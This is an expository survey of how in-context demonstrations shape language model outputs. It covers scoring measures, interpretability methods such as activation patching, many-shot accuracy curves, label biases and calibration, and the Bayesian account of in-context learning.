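# How in-context demonstrations change a language model's outputs as their number grows

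## Demonstrations, logits and the tools for looking inside a model

A language model is a neural network that takes text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. People can adapt it to a new task by training it further on examples, which changes its weights (the billions of numbers set during training). They can also put worked examples in the prompt before the question, which leaves the weights unchanged. The model's ability to carry out a task from these examples is called in-context learning. It often works, but researchers still disagree about how.

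Each input-output example in the prompt is a demonstration, or shot, and the final input, which the model has to answer, is the query. A prompt with n demonstrations is "n-shot", and "many-shot" means dozens to thousands. Here is a four-shot prompt:

```
The hotel room smelled of damp -> bar
Our daughter laughed all the way home -> foo
The parcel arrived in pieces -> bar
A quiet morning by the lake -> foo
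Nobody picked up the phone for an hour ->
```

A capable model will usually continue with "bar". Nothing in ordinary text ties "bar" to bad experiences, so the model can't have memorised the pairing and must get it from the four lines above the query. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied prompts like this in three models of three to four billion parameters. When they swapped the two invented words throughout a prompt, the models' preferred answer swapped too.

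With labels like "positive" and "negative", a model could do well just by knowing what the words mean. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) therefore replaced such labels with "foo" and "bar", to separate what a model takes from the prompt and what it already associates with the words. *Label Words are Anchors* (2023) reports that, with unrelated labels, the older models GPT2-XL and GPT-J-6B did about as well as guessing, while LLaMA-33B reached 83.0% on film reviews with eight demonstrations per class.

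Demonstrations change the model's answer without changing its weights. Explaining why the answer changes requires a rough picture of how the model turns a prompt into an answer.

### From prompt to probabilities

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One version of Llama splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). In the models that Gao and Gao used, "foo" and "bar" are one token each, so the answer is easy to score.

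Each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then goes up through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: components read from it and add to it, and whatever one component adds stays there unless a later one removes it. At any layer, then,

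residual stream = starting vector + everything the attention heads and MLPs below have added.

(An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, transforms the vector at one position without using the vectors at other positions.) Much of what follows relies on this being a plain sum, because a sum can be split into its terms.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes query, key and value vectors from the residual stream. (This query vector is different from the query at the end of the prompt.) To update the final position, the head scores every position so far by taking the dot product of the final position's query with that position's key and dividing by the square root of the vectors' dimension. Softmax then turns the scores into weights by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11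 and 0.11. The head uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors, multiplies it by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

An attention head can draw only on its own position and earlier ones, so the fourth demonstration can absorb information from the first three, but not the reverse. The head's attention weights always sum to one, even when no position holds useful information. In that case, much of the weight often goes to the first token, which is then called an attention sink.

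After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the residual stream into one raw score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

The matrices that produce queries, keys and values are fixed, but the vectors they produce depend on the prompt, so attention mixes information differently for each prompt. This explains how a model with fixed weights can behave differently from one prompt to the next. It is harder to explain what those matrices compute when the prompt contains demonstrations.

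### Scoring the answer

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of queries on which the model gives the right label a higher probability than the other label. Some experiments use a stricter test, in which the right label must be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary. Another measure is the log-probability of the right answer, which is zero when the model gives that answer a probability of one and negative otherwise. The negative log-likelihood is the same number with its sign flipped. Because the model makes a prediction at every position, one prompt with fifty demonstrations yields fifty such values, one at each label, which together give the negative log-likelihood per shot.

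The margin is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the rival answer. It is measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, and a margin of 2 nats means the correct answer is about seven times as probable as the rival under the model. For one-token labels, the margin is the difference between the two labels' logits. The log-odds of any claim is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it is true to the probability that it is false. If "foo" and "bar" are the only candidates, the margin is the log-odds of the correct answer, and that answer's two-way probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)).

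Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the margin on a single query rises as follows.

| Shots | Margin (nats) | Two-way probability | Negative log-likelihood (two-way) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 8 | +0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 16 | +1.2 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 1 |

The margin rose at every step, and the largest increase came first, but the last column alone would suggest that the model suddenly became able to do the task between four and eight shots. Averaging over many queries smooths the accuracy curve, because their margins cross zero at different shot counts, but the average still doesn't show how far each margin is from zero. The next section presents curves that researchers have measured.

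Every other measure also hides something, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Probability distorts differences between logits, since adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. Log-probability levels off once the right answer is already the most likely.

Negative log-likelihood also combines learning the format with learning which label goes with which sentence. A model that has learned only that the next token is "foo" or "bar", and gives each a probability of one half, already has a negative log-likelihood of 0.69 nats (the logarithm of 2). Uniform guessing over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would give 11.5 nats. Nearly all of the fall in that curve can therefore come from learning the format, before the model has learned anything from the pairing of sentences with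 labels.

The margin avoids this problem by ignoring every token outside the pair, but it therefore doesn't show whether the model is likely to output either token. If "bar" has a probability of 0.001 and "foo" 0.0003, the margin is +1.2 nats, although the model will almost certainly output something else. The log-odds of "bar" against all other tokens are about −6.9, so a log-odds figure is hard to interpret without knowing which alternatives it includes. A margin can also improve because the wrong answer became less likely. Crude damage to the model that pushes all probabilities towards equality will raise a negative margin towards zero, which can be mistaken for a repair.

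The choice of measure also matters when studying a model's internals. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports the same experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL with two measures. A ratio of how strongly the effect concentrates on the subject's last token was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures and trusting logit difference most when the measures disagree. That seems right for demonstrations too, provided researchers also check each label's probability separately.

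### Tools that read

The logit lens applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last. This gives a ranking of tokens at each layer, a rough history of the prediction. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave Llama-3.2-1B prompts in which all eight demonstrations carried the same label, which was wrong for the query. Through the lens, the right answer was ahead nearly 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11, and 0% of the time by layer 14. This is suggestive, but the lens assumes that middle layers store information in the format the output layer expects, and they may not. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) showed that the logit lens gave nothing interpretable on GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. The tuned lens learns a separate correction for each layer. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, weights a vector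 by its average influence on later outputs. *MicroLens* (2026) tested it on Gemma-3-4B and found that it picked up answers a layer or two earlier than the logit lens. Even a good lens shows only that a word can be recovered from the vector, not whether later layers use it.

Direct logit attribution exploits the sum. Take the direction w that separates "bar" from "foo" in the unembedding, and multiply each component's output by it:

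margin = (w·e + Σ w·a + Σ w·m) / ρ

Here e is the starting vector, the a's are the outputs of the attention heads, the m's are the outputs of the MLPs, and ρ is a scale factor from the model's final normalisation step. Gao and Gao compared this total with the model's own margin and found a mean error below 0.05 nats. The total is accurate, but the method credits everything to whichever component wrote last. In Qwen3-4B, heads in the last six layers wrote +0.66 of a +0.68-nat margin, but other experiments in the same work traced much of what they wrote to heads in earlier layers. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, also found that later layers in a small model erase some of what earlier layers write, so a head can get a high score for a contribution that never reaches the output.

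A linear probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the class of a sentence, from the model's internal vectors. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from those vectors, but not that the model uses it, and a flexible enough probe can do well by fitting noise. The usual check, described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is to train a second probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a common problem in which a probe decodes a property with high accuracy, but shifting the model's vectors along the probe's direction does not reliably change the model's behaviour.

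### Tools that intervene

Ablation removes a component's output and measures how much worse the model performs. Researchers can set the output to zero, replace it with its mean, or swap in its value from another prompt, and the choice can substantially change the result. When Gao and Gao kept a chosen set of heads and replaced the outputs of all others with their means over ordinary text, the chosen set did no better than a random one, but it did much better when the means came from closely matched prompts.

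A large drop in performance after an ablation is good evidence that the model relied on the component, at least on those prompts. A small drop is weak evidence either way, because other components may compensate for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where they made up about 70% of it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that other components switch on in such cases. Of the 81 downstream directions they tested in four models, 52 acted as counterweights, which already opposed the upstream signal and did so less in proportion as the signal shrank. Under either explanation, a single ablation can understate what a component does.

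Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another. For example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". Researchers save the activations from the Louvre run, insert one of them at the same place in the Colosseum run, and measure how far the output moves towards "Paris". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift means that the copied activation carries information about the landmark. In a study of demonstrations, the two prompts might differ in a single label or sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching to ablation in most situations because it holds everything else constant. However, patching doesn't reveal the effect of anything the two prompts share.

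Experimenters mostly patch one place at a time, which leaves a subtler gap. If patching a head moves the logit difference by +0.5, the result doesn't show whether it would still do so if an earlier head changed. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) prove that for idealised linear connections, single-site patching can't detect 30.0% of the dimensions in a class of candidate mechanisms with two sites, and 71.4% with five. When they tested a real connection between two heads in GPT-2 small, the effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. The problem may therefore be mild in practice, though one connection is limited evidence.

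Steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream. If the output shifts as predicted, adding the direction is enough to push the model that way. But a hard enough push in any direction will change the output, so Gao and Gao add theirs at the strength the model itself uses and compare its effect with that of a random direction of the same length. Barez and colleagues point out that even a direction that turns refusals on and off need not be the only or the whole way a model represents refusal.

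### Sufficient is not necessary

Patching can test whether an activation is sufficient to restore the right answer or necessary to maintain it. Both tests use a clean prompt, which the model answers correctly, and a corrupted one, which it doesn't. The clean activation is sufficient if copying it into the corrupted run restores the right answer. It is necessary if replacing it in the clean run with the corrupted activation destroys the right answer.

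Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why restoring a component and breaking it can give different results. If the answer needs both head A and head B (an AND gate), restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, while breaking A alone ruins the answer. If either head is enough (an OR gate), restoring A alone recovers the answer, while breaking A alone does no harm because B still works. An experimenter who ran only one of the two tests would therefore call A crucial in one circuit and irrelevant in the other.

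This split occurs in in-context learning. With the misleading prompts described above, Liu copied the outputs of four heads from a correctly labelled prompt into Pythia-1B and recovered 87.6% of the lost probability of the right answer. But zeroing the heads that direct logit attribution had identified as promoting the wrong label did not reduce the error. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found that removing any one of the heads that fetch labels for the query reduced performance by no more than 0.09 nats. Removing twenty of them together reduced it by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads had no effect. The group was therefore necessary even though no single head in it was. One way to detect such cases is to remove the main heads first and then test which others have become important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used this procedure on GPT-2 small and identified known backup heads with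 a score of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best ranking on the intact model (0.5 is chance).

### Four accounts

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth wrote in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) that there was no consensus on how in-context learning works. There are four current accounts, and some of them can be true together, because a claim about what a model computes doesn't specify which parts compute it. The Bayesian view is that the model learned many tasks in training and uses the demonstrations as evidence of which one the prompt calls for. The learning view is that the model fits a function to the demonstrations during the forward pass, perhaps by something like the gradient descent used in training. The retrieval view is that attention heads find the demonstrations that match the query and copy their labels, much as induction heads copy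 whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The task-vector view is that a few heads combine the demonstrations into a single direction, called a function vector, which can make the model do the task even in a prompt with no demonstrations.

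## How outputs change as demonstrations are added

In 2020 Brown and colleagues showed that GPT-3, given a few demonstrations, could compete with models fine-tuned for a single task. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at once, which left room for a few dozen short demonstrations. By 2024 some models could read 128,000 tokens, and two groups, Agarwal and colleagues and Bertsch and colleagues, tested prompts with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* that both groups found substantial gains over few-shot prompts on various tasks. Later results are more mixed.

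### Rise and plateau

Some of the smoothest accuracy curves come from sorting text into many categories. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used Banking77, a set of bank customers' messages with 77 possible intents. Llama 3.1 8B improved steadily up to about 50 to 70 demonstrations per intent (roughly 3,900 to 5,400 in all), then levelled off. Llama 3.3 70B started out more accurate, but its lead shrank as the prompt grew, and its accuracy fell at the largest count.

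The number of demonstrations at which accuracy levels off depends on how they are chosen. In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two Gemini models up to 200 demonstrations of sorting questions into 50 types. Accuracy hardly changed after 50 demonstrations when they chose the ones most similar to each query, but it was still rising at 200 when they chose at random. Choosing by similarity uses the most similar demonstrations first, so each later one adds less. A plateau at 50 therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model can't use more demonstrations.

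Some tasks have little room for improvement. Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025), in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, report that GPT-4.1 averaged 87.1% on eight reasoning puzzles with eight demonstrations and 91.0% with 100 or 150. They chose those puzzles because many-shot prompts helped on them, so this gain is close to a best case. They found no gain from many-shot prompts on school and competition mathematics or on graduate-level science questions. They suspect that GPT-4.1 had already learned the material and needed only a few demonstrations to apply it.

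Demonstrations can also include worked solutions. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with up to 128 of these. As demonstrations were added, performance on reasoning tasks was unstable and often fell in ordinary chat models, but rose in models trained to reason at length before answering. The rise was sometimes abrupt. Qwen3-14B scored 66.2%, 65.8% and 65.1% on geometry problems with 16, 32 and 64 demonstrations, then 73.1% with 128. GPT-5.2 stayed between 74.7% and 76.0% over the same range.

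### The first few shots

Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, studied the effect of the first few demonstrations. They asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four topics and scored them by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each topic and averages the results. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | 0 shots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
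| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

The two proprietary models, Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini, gained at most 0.036 and 0.052, while Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.34. Neither proprietary model's gain was statistically significant, and Dwivedi and Soni estimate that they would have needed at least 700 articles to detect gains that small. High starting scores seem to explain the small gains better than ownership does, because the two larger open models also did well with no demonstrations and got worse when demonstrations were added.

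One article can't teach a model much about news topics, so the jump in Llama 3.1 8B's score at the first shot probably comes from showing the model how to write the answer. That fits earlier findings that demonstrations can help even when their labels are random. The dip in Llama 3.3 70B's score is harder to interpret. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that a few demonstrations prompt the model to deliberate when it would have done better to answer directly. However, the lowest score is at two shots, where the prompt can show at most two of the four topics, so the model may have been favouring the topics in its prompt.

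In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) compared the log-probabilities of the permitted labels to avoid the problem of answer format. They tested five models of three to nine billion parameters on natural language inference, where the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. On MNLI, which also has labels for contradiction and neither, Gemma 2 9B's F1 rose only slightly, from 0.799 with no demonstrations to 0.809 with 15. Phi-4-mini's F1 started at 0.508, fell sharply with up to five demonstrations, and reached 0.806 with 15. Llama 3.1 8B did best with a single demonstration on all three datasets in the study.

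An overall score can also improve while the model gets worse at rare answers. In *Evaluating Few-Shot Temporal Reasoning of LLMs for Human Activity Prediction*, a 2026 study of smart homes, accuracy rose from 0.454 with no demonstrations to 0.528 with two, then stayed nearly flat. Average recall per activity, which counts rare and common activities equally, fell from 0.264 to about 0.203 by ten demonstrations.

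Most of these studies report accuracy or F1, so they can't show whether a sudden jump in either score reflects a sudden change in the margin. Researchers working on the Bayesian view have instead fitted S-shaped curves to the model's probabilities.

### When more demonstrations hurt

Zhang, Li and colleagues compared 128 and 1,024 randomly chosen demonstrations on Qwen2.5-72B. Random selection was their baseline for testing a better way to select demonstrations.

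| Task | 128 shots (%) | 1,024 shots (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI: does one sentence imply another? | 61.6 | 55.1 |
| HellaSwag: choose the likeliest ending | 86.6 | 77.6 |
| Break: split a question into steps | 36.7 | 42.1 |
| SMCalFlow: turn a request into a small program | 38.2 | 52.7 |

Performance fell on the two multiple-choice tasks and rose on the two tasks with free-form answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that longer answers give the model more to learn from. The fall on MNLI may be smaller than it looks, since they report 58.2% in their main results for the same model, task and number of shots. There is no such discrepancy for HellaSwag.

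Declines also occur with far fewer demonstrations. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, found that too many examples reduced some models' performance at classifying software requirements. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) describes image-and-text models whose accuracy falls as demonstrations are added, often abruptly and sometimes to below chance. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, found that adding just three worked solutions to competition mathematics problems lowered Ministral 3's score from 87.5% to 68.1%, though it raised Gemma 4's from 67.7% to 77.9%.

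### Why performance falls

One proposed cause is prompt length. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even though the models could retrieve all the relevant information. It fell similarly when that information came right before the question. These inputs were not stacks of demonstrations, but the result shows that extra text can hurt performance even when retrieval succeeds.

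Ministral 3's score fell to 26.5% when Zhang, Xu and colleagues gave it three demonstrations, which were solutions retrieved for their similarity to the query. When they instead gave it three short lessons that a model had drawn from earlier attempts, it scored 87.4%, about the same as with no demonstrations. They conjecture that the shorter prompt made the difference, but the lessons also differ from the solutions in content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

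Prompt length alone can't explain Qwen2.5-72B's results. An MNLI demonstration averages about 43 tokens and an SMCalFlow demonstration about 54, so 1,024 of them take up about 44,000 and 55,000 tokens. Yet the model got worse on MNLI and better on SMCalFlow, which had the longer prompt. Length may hurt performance on both tasks, with the information in the SMCalFlow demonstrations more than making up for it.

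Format errors are another possible cause of the decline. Honda and colleagues read GPT-4.1's answers to the mathematics and science questions and found more format errors with many-shot prompts than with few-shot ones. They attribute part of the decline to these errors. Dwivedi and Soni found an even larger effect. A new program for extracting answers raised the five-shot score of Llama 3.3 70B from 0.256 to 0.785. But their explanation seems inconsistent with their code. The old program, as printed, would have found the label in the wordy answer they give as an example. That answer also seems too long for their 20-token output limit, which would have cut it off before the label.

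Format errors can't explain every decline. Zhang, Li and colleagues restricted Qwen2.5-72B to tokens from the answer options on MNLI and HellaSwag, and its performance still fell. Dikaios and colleagues scored the labels directly, and Llama 3.1 8B still got worse on one dataset as they added demonstrations.

Finally, demonstrations may distract the model by suggesting the wrong method. Chung and colleagues tested this by choosing the demonstrations whose questions were most or least similar to the query. The similar ones worked better on Banking77, but on geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories, they worked worse than both the dissimilar ones and demonstrations chosen without regard to similarity. Two geometry problems can look alike and need different solutions, so a similar demonstration may suggest a method that doesn't fit the query. These results are good evidence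 that the content of demonstrations matters apart from their number, though they don't show how much of the decline in other studies comes from distraction.

### The same demonstrations in a different order

Shuffling the demonstrations changes the output even though it adds no information about the task. Dwivedi and Soni cite 2022 work by Lu and colleagues in which order changed accuracy by up to 30% in some models. Bertsch and colleagues later found that order matters less in many-shot prompts. Upasani and colleagues still saw accuracy on Banking77 vary by 2 to 3% across ten random orders.

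Chung and colleagues found that the effect of demonstration order depends on the task. Across five random orders of the same demonstrations, accuracy varied little for classification, but for reasoning it varied more as they added worked solutions. They also compared two deliberate orders that both kept related problems close together. One moved gradually from topic to topic, and the other shifted abruptly. With 16 geometry demonstrations, GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% with the gradual order and 72.7% with the abrupt one. With 128, it scored 75.1% and 74.5%, so the effect of order on reasoning doesn't always grow with the number of demonstrations.

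### Shifts towards a label

Part of the change in a model's probabilities does not depend on the query. For example, a prompt can make "bar" more likely for every query, including those where the right answer is "foo".

Dikaios and colleagues measured this kind of shift with a single demonstration, using the total variation distance between the predicted and true class shares. This distance is the fraction of predictions that would have to change class for the shares to match. For Llama 3.1 8B on MNLI, it was 0.141 with no demonstration, 0.007 after one labelled "entailment" and 0.296 after one labelled "neutral". For Llama 3.2 3B, a "neutral" demonstration raised it from 0.260 to 0.607. MNLI's three classes are equally common, so a distance of 0.607 means that about 94% of predictions went to a single class (one third plus 0.607).

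For Mistral 7B, however, the demonstration's label made no statistically significant difference to performance. A demonstration labelled "entailment" did not always help either, since Gemma 2's predictions on MNLI matched the true shares best with no demonstration.

Zhao and colleagues identified three such biases in 2021, which *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises:

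- **Majority-label bias:** the model favours the label that appears most often in the prompt.
- **Recency bias:** the model favours labels near the end of the prompt, although some attention heads push the other way.
- **Common-token bias:** the model favours labels that were common in its training text.

Majority-label and recency bias come from the demonstrations, while common-token bias comes from the model. A one-shot prompt can't separate majority-label bias from recency bias, because its only label is both the most frequent and the most recent.

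A simple model shows how bias affects the measures from the previous section. Suppose that the log-odds of "bar" against "foo" for a query x are

log-odds(x) = b + s(x)

where b is the bias of the prompt and s(x) depends on the query. When "bar" is correct, the margin is b + s(x). When "foo" is correct, it is −b − s(x). If half the queries belong to each label, b cancels out of the average margin. It doesn't cancel out of accuracy or negative log-likelihood, so those can change as demonstrations are added even if the model has become no better at telling the two kinds of query apart. On a single query, a rising margin could be entirely bias.

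### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues also proposed a correction, called contextual calibration. The idea is to measure the bias by giving the model a query with no content. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) describes the procedure, which works like this for a prompt where three of the four demonstrations have the label "bar":

1. Keep the instructions and demonstrations as they are, but replace the query with "N/A". Suppose the model gives "bar" a probability of 0.7 and "foo" 0.3, counting only those two labels. With no query to classify, the method treats any departure from 0.5 as bias.
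2. Put the real query back. For "Our train left on time", suppose the model gives "bar" 0.6 and "foo" 0.4, so it wrongly answers "bar".
3. Divide each probability by the one from step 1. This gives 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86 for "bar" and 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33 for "foo".
4. Rescale the results so that they sum to one. "Bar" now has 0.39 and "foo" 0.61, so the answer changes to "foo".

In log-odds, this correction is a subtraction. The "N/A" query gives an estimate of b, ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 nats. The real query had log-odds of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, so its corrected log-odds are 0.41 − 0.85 = −0.44, which favours "foo". A query with a raw probability of 0.9 for "bar" would still get the answer "bar", with a corrected probability of 0.79. Researchers often average over several empty queries, such as "N/A" and a blank string.

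The method depends on an accurate estimate of b. "N/A" may not be neutral, and it can't reveal a bias that appears only with words from the subject at hand. Domain-context calibration therefore uses random words from the same kind of text, as *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) explains. Labels with several tokens introduce another bias that depends on their length, which *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* proposes removing by calibrating the whole label. The bias also changes with the demonstrations, so it must be estimated again for every query if each gets its own set. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies this as a serious computational burden.

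Other estimates often do better. Batch calibration averages the model's log-probabilities over a batch of real queries and subtracts that average from each query's log-probabilities. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, *RBCorr* (2026) found that both batch calibration and the paper's own correction generally improved accuracy more than contextual calibration did.

A better estimate of b can't correct errors in s(x), the part of the log-odds that distinguishes one query from another. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that contextual, domain-context and batch calibration all compare a query's log-odds with a reference point. With two labels and a fixed prompt, each method only moves the cut-off between the labels. If a "foo" query has log-odds of 1.2 in favour of "bar" and a "bar" query has only 0.9, no single cut-off classifies both correctly.

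### What an account has to explain

- **Early gains:** the first one or two demonstrations can produce most of the improvement.
- **Saturation:** further demonstrations add less and less, though the plateau can come after a handful or after thousands.
- **Occasional decline:** more demonstrations can lower accuracy, even when the model can choose only from the permitted answers.
- **Sudden jumps:** accuracy can stay flat or collapse over several shot counts and then rise sharply.
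- **Sensitivity to order:** the same demonstrations can produce different answers when rearranged.

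## The Bayesian view: demonstrations are evidence about the task

Biographies tend to give a person's name, then their nationality, then their occupation. A model trained on many biographies can use the start of one to predict the rest. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that a model uses the same ability when given a prompt of demonstrations. Their example prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

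On this view, each task that the model learned in pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text) starts with a prior probability, which roughly reflects how common it was in that text. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the task's probability given the demonstrations:

posterior of a task = prior × probability of the demonstrations under that task / total

The total is the sum of the same product over all tasks, so the posteriors add up to one. The model doesn't have to settle on a single task, because its prediction is an average over all of them:

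P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | query, task) × P(task | prompt)

As demonstrations accumulate, the posterior concentrates on one task, and the weighted average of the tasks' answers approaches that task's answer. The tasks themselves don't change. In the strict form of the view, demonstrations only select among tasks the model could already do.

### A synthetic world with five tasks

Real training text is too messy for a clean test, so Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called GINC. Its documents come from hidden Markov models, which move randomly through unseen states and emit a token at each one. A "concept" in GINC is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to another, and it represents a task. Each document follows one of five concepts throughout. The training set had 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens.

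Xie and colleagues trained Transformers on these documents, along with LSTMs, an older kind of network without attention heads. They then gave the models prompts with up to 64 demonstrations. Each demonstration was a short sequence from the same concept, with its last token as the label. The models had never seen such prompts, which jump abruptly from the end of one sequence to the start of another, but accuracy still rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. With 64 demonstrations of ten tokens each and a vocabulary of 50, a 16-layer Transformer reached 84.7% and an LSTM 95.8%, so in-context learning doesn't require attention, at least on GINC.

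In-context learning requires a mixture of concepts in the training data. Models trained on a single concept did no better with more demonstrations, and models trained on random transitions between tokens also failed. Models trained on five concepts failed too when the prompts came from new concepts. The Bayesian view predicts this last failure, because evidence cannot raise the probability of a concept whose prior is zero.

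Xie and colleagues also proved that the model's top answer converges to the right one as demonstrations accumulate, provided that the right concept is distinguishable from the others. The difficulty is the abrupt joins between demonstrations. They are improbable in ordinary documents, and they can look like evidence for a wrong concept. For every wrong concept θ, the real evidence in a demonstration must therefore outweigh the most that a join could mislead:

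KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε_start + ε_delim

Here k is the number of tokens in a demonstration, and KLⱼ is the average number of nats by which the right concept predicts token j better than θ does. The two ε terms bound the error from the start of a demonstration and from the delimiter before it. A longer demonstration adds terms to the left side and none to the right, so it meets the condition more easily. The sum includes the input tokens, so inputs help identify the task even apart from their labels. If the condition holds, the log-odds against each wrong concept grow in proportion to the number of demonstrations, and that concept's posterior probability shrinks exponentially.

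The proof applies to mixtures of hidden Markov models that meet several further assumptions. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) stresses that the proof does not extend to arbitrary prompts in natural language. Still, experiments on GINC reproduced two of the awkward behaviors of real models. Reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, and in a version with 12 concepts, a few demonstrations were sometimes worse than none. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unfamiliar format interferes with the model's predictions until the prompt contains enough demonstrations.

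### Why training might produce Bayesian predictions

The way language models are trained gives a reason to expect something like Bayes' rule from them, even though nobody programs it in. Training penalises the model by the negative log-probability it gave each actual next token. Averaged over all text, this penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation follows the preceding words. If the text comes from a mixture of tasks, those frequencies are exactly the posterior-weighted average given above. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) uses this argument to treat an ideally trained model as a Bayesian predictor.

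The argument concerns the model's outputs and doesn't require the model to store a list of tasks or explicitly calculate posteriors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the process as amortised inference, in which the model learns a computationally demanding inference rule once, during pretraining, and reuses it on every prompt.

Real models have limited size and training, so they may fall short of the ideal. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, measured the gap in a case where they could compute the ideal prediction exactly. They trained small Transformers on input-output pairs from two families of linear functions with ten inputs. The first input's coefficient was 3 in one family and −3 in the other, and the other nine coefficients were random. The ideal prediction is a weighted average of the best predictions for each family,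 which shifts toward the correct family's prediction as pairs accumulate. The Transformer's errors and the coefficients implied by its predictions matched the ideal almost exactly at every prompt length.

Panwar and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't need to recognise the task before solving it, because a single weighted average does both. But they trained these models only on such sequences, so the match shows that a Transformer can learn Bayesian prediction without showing that language models learn it from ordinary text.

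### What one demonstration is worth

With two candidate tasks, A and B, Bayes' rule is simplest in log-odds, where multiplication becomes addition:

log-odds of A = prior log-odds + Σ ln[P(demonstration | A) / P(demonstration | B)]

Each term in the sum is the evidence from one demonstration, and it can be zero. Tong and colleagues give the example of a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the USA. Tokyo and Paris are each both the capital and the largest city of their country, so they fit the tasks of naming the capital and naming the largest city equally well, and each contributes ln 1 = 0. Only the prior determines whether Washington or New York is more probable. Adding a demonstration that pairs Australia with Sydney would nearly rule out the capital task. Similarly, demonstrations that all carry one label, like those Liu used, are evidence for a task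 that always gives that label.

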